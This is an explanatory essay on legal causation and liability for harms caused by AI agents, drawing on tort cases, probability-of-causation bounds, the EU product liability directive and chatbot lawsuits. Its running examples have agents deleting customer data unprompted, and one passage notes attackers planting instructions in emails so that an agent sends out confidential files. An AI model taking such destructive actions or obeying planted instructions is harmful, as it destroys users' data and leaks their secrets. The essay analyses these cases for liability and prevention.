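In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied how people judge a human and an AI that share the driving. In their simulation, the human knows about road closures and the AI knows about traffic jams. Partway through the trip, the AI asks the human to decide who should drive the rest of the way. Fifty participants watched 16 trips in which the car failed to reach the human's workplace on time, and rated each driver's responsibility from 0 to 100. The trips came in pairs that differed only in whether the opposite decision would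 have got the car there on time.

Participants rated the human about 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so there may be no effect. They also held the human more responsible when the decision was wrong given what the human knew at the time. The AI's average rating did not change with the quality of the human's decision.

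A model that combined how expected the opposite decision was with its chance of success had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' average ratings of the human. For ratings of the AI, the number of steps it had driven had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a counterfactual model. This may be because the AI had a supporting role, since the human always decided who would drive. Ratings of the AI also varied little between trips. Participants differed a great deal from one another. The number of steps driven best predicted ratings of the human for 21 of the 50 participants, while the full model was best for only 3.

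People's judgments also depend on how two acts combine. According to Beckers, Kirfel and Lagnado found that people hold the person who acted unusually more responsible when a result needs both acts, and less responsible when either act is enough. The maintenance loss needed both errors, so people might put more blame on the rarer one, which also gets the larger share under the Shapley value.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that participants generally blamed artificial agents about as much as humans or corporations. Unexpectedly, participants blamed an artificial agent less, and thought it had known less, when it caused harm than when it avoided harm by luck. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people are trying to avoid a responsibility gap, a harm that nobody can properly answer for. If incident reviewers judge in the same way, they may be most lenient towards an agent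 in the runs where it did damage.

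## How can causation by an AI decision be proved in court?

To get compensation in a negligence claim, the injured person must prove both that an act was careless and that it was a factual cause of the harm. How far liability extends to later consequences is a separate question.

The American *Restatement (Third) of Torts* states the but-for test in section 26, and English courts use it too. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a doctor refused to examine a night watchman who had drunk tea poisoned with arsenic. The watchman died, but treatment would have come too late to save him, so the refusal did not cause his death. In the maintenance run, both errors pass the but-for test.

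Courts make an exception when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railway's fire merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court approved asking whether the railway's fire was a "material or substantial" part of the cause. In such cases, Section 27 of the Restatement now treats each act as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the harm at the same time.

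California still uses the "substantial factor" test for negligence claims in general. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) for this rule. The state's standard jury instruction mostly restores the but-for test, although the phrase sounds as if it requires a large contribution. Under that instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. A developer could not avoid liability by pointing out that skipping the backup raised the risk by only 0.21.

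Defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set helps when many small acts combine. In a 2021 insurance case, *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch*, the UK Supreme Court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person was necessary, but the court thought each person's part should count as a cause. If 13 were enough, each person belongs to a group of 13 that would have failed without them. The same reasoning applies to 20 AI agents that together overload a server when fewer would have been enough.

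The claimant must prove that causation is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. If the claimant does so, the court treats causation as certain. In *Re B* (2008), the English judge Lord Hoffmann described this as a binary system in which "the only values are 0 and 1". A claimant therefore recovers everything if the probability of causation is 51%, but nothing if it is 49%.

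### From rerun rates to the balance of probabilities

Reruns give two rates. Let p be the rate of harm with the act and q the rate without it. The court wants to know the probability of necessity, which is the chance that this harm would not have happened without the act. In *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, Tian and Pearl derived the sharpest limits that data alone can set. For a randomised act, the probability of necessity lies between

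max(0, (p − q)/p) and min(1, (1 − q)/p)

These are the earlier bounds for same-luck counterfactuals, with "no harm" as the other outcome.

| Harm rate with the act (p) | Harm rate without it (q) | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

To see where the limits come from, imagine how 100 runs would each go with the act and without it. In the first row, 30 end in harm with the act and 10 without it. If those 10 are all among the 30, the act was necessary for the other 20, which is two thirds of the harms. If none of them are, it was necessary for all 30. In the last row, 50 runs would escape harm without the act. Only 10 escape with it, so at least 40 of the 50, and at most all 50, are among the 90 runs harmed with the act.

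A claimant with the rates in the first row has proved causation, since even the lowest value in the range is above one half. The other two ranges include one half, so the rates alone are not enough to decide those cases. The second row has the same rates as the unclear log entry in the earlier example, where the two equations for the agent gave 1/3 and 1, the two ends of this range.

Tian and Pearl also show that further assumptions can reduce the range to a single value. If the act never prevents the harm, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit. The third claimant would then lose, with a probability of 0.44. The assumption is reasonable for a skipped backup, since making a backup rarely destroys data. It is much less reasonable for a change in wording, which may cause an error in one run and prevent one in another.

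The maintenance run is an easy case, because the probability of necessity for the skipped backup is 1 if backups always work and at least 0.90 if one in ten is unreadable. Sampling error could lower this probability. The earlier reruns produced 15 losses in 50 without a backup and none in 50 with one, so the probability of loss could plausibly be as low as 0.19 without a backup (p) and as high as 0.07 with one (q). The probability of necessity would then be at least 0.63, which still satisfies the civil standard.

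The formula requires that whether a run contained the act did not depend on anything else connected with the risk. An evaluator can meet this condition by forcing the act in some reruns and preventing it in others. A company's ordinary records may not meet it. For example, if the agent mostly skips backups when a disk is nearly full, and full disks also make wrong deletions more likely, an estimate based on the records will overstate the effect of skipping the backup.

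### Doubled risk, and the step from the group to one person

The lower limit is above one half exactly when p is more than twice q. This reasoning underlies a rule of thumb in drug and chemical cases that a doubled risk proves causation. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required a doubling of risk to prove that the implants caused a particular woman's disease.

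A doubled risk is therefore enough if the rates are right and apply to the claimant, but it is not required. In the second row of the table, the risk rises by only half, but the act may still have been necessary for every harm. A claimant may also have evidence about their own case. If the log shows that the agent misread the unclear entry and chose the folder for that reason, the average rates matter much less. American courts are divided on whether to require a doubling, according to *Causality and Association* (2007). In an Australian case on asbestos and kidney cancer, the judge Spigelman accepted that epidemiology could prove causation in an individual case, alone or with other evidence. But the court wanted some evidence that asbestos had reached this patient's kidney, not just that it could.

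Dawid and Musio note that legal scholars call the step from the group to the individual "G2i". Dawid, Musio and Murtas warn in *The Probability of Causation* (2017) that scientific evidence can at best give a range for the probability that an exposure caused one person's illness.

The rates also have to come from the right group. Suppose half of a company's customers have large servers and half have small ones. An agent's shortcut raises the rate of loss from 0.20 to 0.50 on large servers and lowers it from 0.20 to 0.10 on small ones. Overall, the rate is 0.30 with the shortcut and 0.20 without it, so no customer could win on the overall rates. Using the rates for large servers, a customer with one can show a probability of at least 0.60 that the shortcut caused the loss. For a customer with a small server, the lower limit is 0. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki,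 2012) derives narrower bounds from extra measurements of this kind and names legal responsibility as one use for them. Reruns can narrow the group much further than medical statistics can, because they can start from the claimant's own server, files and messages, so that only the randomness differs between runs.

Sometimes it is uncertain whether the agent acted at all. In such cases, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid et al., 2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure, here the agent's act, took place. Suppose reruns give a probability of causation of 0.67, but the logs are incomplete and there is a 30% chance that an employee changed the files instead of the agent. The product is 0.67 × 0.70, or about 0.47, so the probability is now below one half in a case that had looked proved.

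### Harm that depends on a person's response

In several recent American lawsuits, families blame a chatbot for a death. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida let most claims against Character Technologies go ahead, including wrongful death. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. Neither ruling decided what caused the deaths, because both came before trial.

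OpenAI has disputed causation in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim in a filing that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors from years before he used it. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* expects courts to decide causation case by case because many factors influence suicide.

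Earlier risk factors do not rule out the chatbot as a but-for cause, because it can take both a vulnerable person and a harmful conversation to cause a death. The chatbot's repeated advice to seek help does not rule it out either, if its other replies did harm. But a claimant still has to show that the death would probably not have happened without those replies. An expert could restore the conversation and rerun the model to measure how often it gives a safer answer. This test can't show how the person would have responded to a safer answer, so the court has to infer that from medical evidence, witnesses and what the person wrote.

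### Rules for cases that nobody can prove

Courts sometimes relax the ordinary rule when it would leave every claimant with nothing. Some compensate claimants for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a claim for a patient whose doctor's negligence had reduced his chance of surviving cancer. The court multiplied the full damages by the fall in that chance. If negligence cuts the chance of survival from 45% to 15%, the family receives 30% of the full damages.

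English courts have mostly refused to award damages for physical injuries in proportion to the chance that the defendant caused them. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy fell from a tree and a hospital missed his hip injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been disabled anyway, and awarded a quarter of the damages. The House of Lords overturned the award. It reasoned that whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall to prevent the disability was a fact about the past, and that on the balance of probabilities they had not.

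In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos at several jobs and developed mesothelioma, a cancer, but no one could show scientifically whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an employer owed full damages even though it had raised a woman's risk by only 18% above the background level in her town. If its asbestos prevented no cancers, the probability of necessity was 0.18/1.18, or about 0.15. English courts have kept this exception to the usual test for causation narrow.

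The rules lead to very different totals of compensation. Suppose 100 customers are exposed to an agent's act that never prevents a loss, and 30 of them lose their data. The table gives the compensation in units of one customer's loss.

| Rule | Rate without the act 0.20 | Rate without the act 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the act actually added | 10 | 20 |
| Balance of probabilities, using rates alone | 0 | 30 |
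| Lost chance, with the *Matsuyama* formula | 3 | 6 |
| Each loss multiplied by (p − q)/p | 10 | 20 |
| Material increase in risk, full damages | 30 | 30 |

The *Matsuyama* formula awards too little here because it gives the 30 customers who lost their data 10% or 20% of their damages and gives nothing to the other 70, who were also exposed to the risk. Multiplying each loss by (p − q)/p instead makes the total equal the damage the act did.

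That share seems the best fit for a random agent when reruns can measure the rates and nobody can recover the random draws from the original run. But some customers will get too much and others too little. The share also depends on the assumption that the act never prevents a loss, and if that is false, the true share could be higher. If the company saved the random numbers, a court may not need the share. Experts can then work out how the draws would have fallen, which is a question of fact like the state of the boy's blood vessels in *Hotson*, although the result of an exact replay can depend on irrelevant details such as the length of a message.

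Market-share liability applies when a claimant cannot identify which company made the product that caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market, and each maker had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it had not made the pills.

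A similar problem arises if a service sends each request to one of several models and keeps no record of which one answered. However, the companies in *Sindell* sold the same drug, whereas models have different error rates. Suppose model A handles 60% of requests and makes a fatal error in 1% of them, while model B handles 40% and makes that error in 6%. Of every 1,000 requests, A makes 6 fatal errors and B makes 24. Dividing damages by market share would make A's developer pay 60%, even though the chance that A made the error is only 20%.

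### Will a court accept reruns as evidence?

American federal courts admit expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering it must show that it more likely than not rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, its error rate and how widely specialists accept it. Reruns do well on testability, because an opposing expert with access to the same model can repeat them.

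Courts have long distinguished illustrations of an expert's opinion from calculations that produce new evidence. In *People v. Duenas* (2012), the California Supreme Court treated a computer animation as an illustration of testimony, but said that a simulation based on a new scientific technique is admissible only with proof that the technique is generally accepted. Reruns of an AI agent count as simulations because the expert's conclusion comes from them.

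An experiment presented as a recreation of an accident must also resemble it. In *Jackson v. Fletcher* (1981), a federal appeals court put the burden of showing substantial similarity on the party offering the experiment. For an AI agent, a replay certificate could help meet that burden, but a rerun on a later model would be easy to challenge.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge objected to the inconsistency of an AI system's answers. An expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall what he had asked it. The judge put a single question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different figures, which he thought cast doubt on its reliability. This objection is sound when a party offers one output as the right answer. It is weaker against 50 reruns that measure how often an agent errs, because their purpose is to measure that variation.

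Selective reporting is a greater danger. In 2024 OpenAI complained in a copyright case that the *New York Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. The newspaper was trying to show what the model could do, and a few rare results may be enough for that. But an expert who claims to show how often a model does something must count every attempt. The expert should choose the comparison before seeing any results and report all the reruns.

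A proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. It would stop a party from avoiding those requirements by submitting an AI system's own analysis of why a run failed instead of expert testimony.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

A customer usually has neither the logs nor the model. To address this, the EU's Directive 2024/2853 on defective products requires disclosure and, in some cases, presumes causation. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. The text, as reproduced by Lexaris, expressly counts software as a product.

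The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 directive. But a product substantially modified through an update or continuous learning counts as new, so an agent already on sale could come under the new rules later.

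Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. A family could therefore claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but a company in PocketOS's position could not.

Article 10, in the text published by the Council of the EU, still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. It then tells courts when to presume part of this:

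| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

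The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's recitals, which explain its articles, give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something too difficult to require a claimant to explain. In such cases, the claimant has to show only that the defect is a likely cause. This helps claimants a lot in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, but less in Ireland, where courts already require only that it be more likely than not.

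A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so one bad run by a very reliable agent may not prove a defect. A defect would be much easier to prove in an agent that deletes the wrong folder in 30% of runs. Lost files are typical of that defect, so the court would presume that the defect caused the loss, and the developer would have to show that something else did.

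The defence can then use reruns as evidence. If the loss happens in 90% of runs with the defect and 60% without it, the probability of necessity is between 0.33 and 0.44. The loss would probably have happened anyway, which is a good argument for rebutting the presumption. If the rates are 90% and 50%, the range is 0.44 to 0.56. Because that range spans 0.5, the reruns are inconclusive, and the claimant could win on the presumption.

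Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case obtain relevant evidence the defendant has at its disposal, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. The duty to disclose also covers new documents that the defendant makes by compiling or classifying existing evidence. Running an agent 50 more times creates new evidence, so a claimant probably could not demand reruns under this wording. They might instead get the logs and settings that an expert needs, if the company still has them.

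A claimant generally must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and no later than ten years after the product went on the market. The logs may be gone by then. If EU or national law required the product to record its operation and it had no means of doing so, the court presumes a defect. The directive is unclear about what follows when a company lawfully deletes its logs before anyone complains.

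If two companies' defective agents contributed to the same loss, the claimant can recover all of it from either company. For example, if one company's agent skipped the backup of the family's photographs and another's deleted the folder, the family does not need to work out each company's share. The companies can divide the compensation between themselves afterwards under national law.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and five had made no known progress. Finland and Sweden proposed easier tests than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

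Germany scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that parliament passed the law and that it applies from 9 December. The Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). An EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so claimants in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules. Courts in those countries must interpret the old rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

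A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants, including businesses, in cases based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that this output or failure caused the damage. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. For now, a business that loses its database because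 of someone else's agent must rely on its contract or ordinary national law, and must prove the causal link itself.

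## Which later harms count as consequences of the decision?

If the maintenance agent had begun its run with a harmless greeting, rerunning it from that point with a new greeting would avoid the data loss 91% of the time, because the agent would also make every later choice afresh. An evaluator who did this once and checked only whether the harm had gone away would usually conclude that the greeting caused the loss. If the run had begun with 40 irrelevant steps, about 36 of them would pass this loose but-for test. The test is even less useful for rare harms, because almost every early step passes when only one run in 1,000 ends in loss.

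Courts faced this problem long before AI. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch* (1899), a Pennsylvania tram was going over the speed limit when the wind blew a tree onto it. At a legal speed, the tram would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. The court still held that speeding had not caused the driver's injury, because the speed had brought him to that spot at that moment only by chance.

A test that requires a cause to raise the probability of the harm also excludes the greeting's wording and the tram's speed. The chance of loss is 0.09 however the greeting is worded, and a fast tram is no more likely than a slow one to be under a falling tree.

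However, this test doesn't tell an investigator where to stop. Suppose the server belongs to a small architecture firm. Losing the files raises the firm's chance of missing a deadline from 0.10 to 0.50. A missed deadline raises its chance of losing its main client from 0.05 to 0.40, and losing the client raises its chance of closing from 0.02 to 0.20. If each event depends only on the one before, the skipped backup has these effects:

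| Later event | Chance with a backup | Chance without a backup | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files lost | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Deadline missed | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Client lost | 0.085 | 0.127 | 0.042 |
| Firm closes | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.008 |

The rise for the last event is the product of the rises along the chain, 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.18. It gets smaller with every link but reaches zero only if some link has no effect. An investigator could ignore any rise below 0.01, but somebody would have to choose that number, and the investigator would then have to excuse a careless act that raised the chance of a death by 0.008. The test also lets the investigator go further back. Buying the agent raised the chance of loss from 0 to 0.09, so the purchase passes the test too.

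### Foreseeability and the risk standard

Courts first settle factual causation, then decide how far liability extends. American lawyers traditionally call this second question proximate cause, and the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* calls it scope of liability.

One common limit is foreseeability. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council, then Australia's highest court of appeal, held that the ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire, because a reasonable person would not have foreseen that oil floating on water could burn.

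Section 29 of the Restatement uses a risk standard, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone. An unloaded gun could have broken her toe too, so the injury did not result from that risk and the hunter is not liable for it.

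Skipping a backup is careless because files may be lost, so the loss of the files is within the scope of liability. If a technician comes to recover the disk and slips on the stairs, the injury is outside that scope, even though the technician would not have come if there had been a backup. The missed deadline is harder to classify. Businesses keep backups partly to avoid such disruption, but many courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship.

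Both limits depend on how one describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him. The House of Lords held that the employer was liable because burns were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. This matters for AI agents because a developer can rarely predict the exact steps of a run. A developer who knows that its agent sometimes deletes the wrong folder could not escape liability by showing that nobody foresaw the exact sequence of commands. But a claimant can also describe the harm too broadly, for example as "the agent did something damaging", which would make every harm foreseeable.

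### When another person acts in between

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that the limits come from the way people ordinarily think about causes. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, he caused the forest fire, but if the flames are dying and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused it.

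According to Hart and Honoré, the causal chain breaks when another person takes advantage of the situation through a free, deliberate and informed act. It also breaks when there is an extraordinary coincidence, such as a tree falling on a man whom someone has just knocked to the ground. A person who acts under threat, by mistake or without knowing the facts does not usually break the chain. They also recognise weaker connections, where one person gives another a reason or an opportunity to do harm.

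Other lawyers see the limits as policy choices. In his dissent in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), Judge William Andrews wrote that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point". The Restatement also separates the limits from causation. Section 34 applies the risk standard to other people's acts, so even a deliberate one does not automatically end liability.

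*Stansbie v Troman* (1948) is a good test of the two views. A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took some jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, so on Hart and Honoré's account the decorator only gave him an opportunity. The Court of Appeal still made the decorator pay, because thieves were the reason he should have locked the door. If the owner had told him to leave the door unlocked, he would probably owe nothing, even though the chain of events would be the same.

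Hart and Honoré can accept both results by saying that the decorator is liable because he had a duty to guard the house, not because he caused the theft. The two views then agree about who pays, but the comparison still supports the policy view of where liability ends, because changing only the duty changed the answer. Analysing a causal model could not show this difference unless the model included the duty.

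### Users, other agents, attackers and reviewers

The same two approaches can be applied to the people and systems that often stand between an AI agent's decision and a harm:

| What comes between | Hart and Honoré | Risk standard |
|---|---|---|
| A user trusts the agent's wrong advice | The chain holds, because the user does not know the facts | Within scope if bad advice was the risk |
| A user knowingly misuses the agent | The chain breaks | Within scope if the developer should have guarded against this misuse |
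| A second AI agent acts on the first one's output | The chain holds unless the reaction was a freak event | Within scope if such a reaction was part of the risk |
| An attacker plants an instruction | The chain breaks, and the developer gave only an opportunity | Within scope if the developer should have guarded against such attacks |
| A reviewer approves the action without reading it | The chain holds, because the reviewer did not mean to do harm | Within scope if careless review was part of the risk |

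Suppose one company's agent wrongly labels a folder "temporary" and another company's agent deletes it. Hart and Honoré's main test is about human choice, so it is hard to apply to the second agent. That agent is not a legal person who could take over responsibility, so a court would probably treat its action as an event and ask what each company should have done. Errors at a known rate are an ordinary risk of connecting two agents, so an unlucky random draw by the second agent is not a coincidence like the falling tree. If reruns show that the second agent deletes wrongly labelled folders 30% of the time, its company can hardly call the deletion a coincidence.

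The two approaches differ more on planted instructions. An attacker who hides a command in an email acts deliberately, but developers have known about such attacks for years. A developer who lets an agent both read strangers' emails and send out confidential files is much like the decorator who left the door unlocked. The case for liability is weaker if the attacker used a method nobody had seen before and the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

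Suppose the maintenance agent must ask an employee before deleting anything, and the employee catches nine in ten wrong deletions. If the employee misses one, the agent's error and the employee's are both but-for causes of the loss. The company introduced the check because it expected the agent to make mistakes, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day predictably stop reading them. The employee's lapse is therefore unlikely to free the company from liability, although it may reduce someone else's share.

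### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025, a Florida jury considered a case in which a human check on an automated system had failed. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to find it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

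Tesla argued that McGee was the only proximate cause. He had admitted that it was his job to drive safely, and the company said he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused to end the case on that ground (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She held that an injury can have several proximate causes, and that a cause need not be the main one. The claimants had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla let them use it on roads it could not handle. She accepted that McGee's phone might have distracted him whatever the design, but the claimants did not have to rule that out to get a trial.

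McGee's record with the system helps explain why a jury could see his inattention as foreseeable. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times in three months for ignoring its warnings, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. He could switch it back on by shifting into park and then back into drive. One of the claimants' experts said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Distraction is the danger that a driver-monitoring system is supposed to reduce, so under the risk standard, the driver's distraction does not take the crash outside the scope of liability.

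Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* recounts that in August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). If the crash needed both the defect and the distraction, a Shapley division with equal weights would have given Tesla half. But the jury was dividing fault, and it evidently thought McGee's was greater.

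Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages by about $70 million.

After the trial, Tesla repeated that McGee was the sole cause, so the appeal may also test the causal reasoning. In an unrelated case in May 2026, the federal appeals court for Florida applied the state's rule that a dangerous activity must foreseeably cause the specific harm (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). Juries usually decide whether it did, but judges can decide in clear cases. In 2025 the same court had rejected a negligence claim because no reasonable jury could have found that the defendant's conduct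 foreseeably caused the injury (Eleventh Circuit, 2025).

Other Autopilot cases show how much depends on the driver's actions. In the first trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette's account. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board examined a crash in which a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. This finding makes it harder to blame the system's steering or braking, but it does not settle whether the design encouraged the driver's mistake.

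*Benavides* may be the closest case so far to one about an agent that acts, although Autopilot is not a language-model agent. No court seems to have decided how far liability extends when an agent like the one at PocketOS decides on its own to destroy data.

### Chatbots and suicide

When a user dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, the user performs the last act in the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks this chain. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had damaged the person's mental state so badly that they could not choose freely, and cases where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (2000), a prisoner of sound mind hanged himself in a cell after officers failed to take precautions. The House of Lords held that the police could not avoid liability by blaming an act they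 had a duty to prevent, but it halved the damages because the prisoner was also responsible for his death.

The suits against chatbot companies therefore depend partly on whether the companies owed users a similar duty. A police force has custody of a prisoner and knows who he is, while a chatbot company may know only what the user types. But some users reveal a lot in what they type, and a company whose software can recognise a risk of suicide will find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The user's age also matters, because a child's act is harder to regard as free and informed.

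Few courts have reached these questions. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case and several others, so no jury decided what caused those deaths. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's death. In October 2026 the claimants' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No jury has yet tested the allegations against OpenAI.

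Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit from October, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If she followed the schedule because she thought it was safe, her act was not an informed choice to harm herself, so on Hart and Honoré's account it would not break the causal chain. A dangerous dose is also an obvious risk of medical advice. OpenAI could still argue that she knew she should ask a doctor. In *Benavides*, Bloom cited a line from the Character.AI ruling that a claimant's knowledge of a product's risks rules out proximate cause. But she held that a jury could find that McGee had not understood what Autopilot would fail to do, even though he knew he was responsible for the car.

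### "Directly or indirectly" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, which it defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms. The harms include death, serious damage to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports are meant to warn the authorities, who can look for patterns across many of them, so it makes sense to count a wider range of consequences here than in a claim for compensation.

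The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test. An incident or malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The harm may come about through another person's decision. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan.

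The words "in its concrete form" solve the problem of the two agents that both tried to delete the customer table. Without the first command, the other agent's command would have deleted the table a minute later, so one could say that the concrete harm was different. But if any earlier event could be a candidate, the same words would make far too many events count as causes. A different greeting, for example, might also change when the maintenance agent lost the data, or which files it lost. The draft avoids most of these cases because it allows only an incident or malfunction as the cause, and a normal greeting is neither.

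The draft also has its own foreseeability test, which covers a system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes incidents that result from wrong, unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. A doctor who trusts a system's misreading of an image is using the system as its makers expect. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is harder to classify, because the carelessness is a user's error but a predictable one. The exclusion does not mention outside attackers.

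Companies that report such incidents must also investigate them. Until they have told the authorities, they must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples are software updates and changes to log files, either of which could make a replay impossible.

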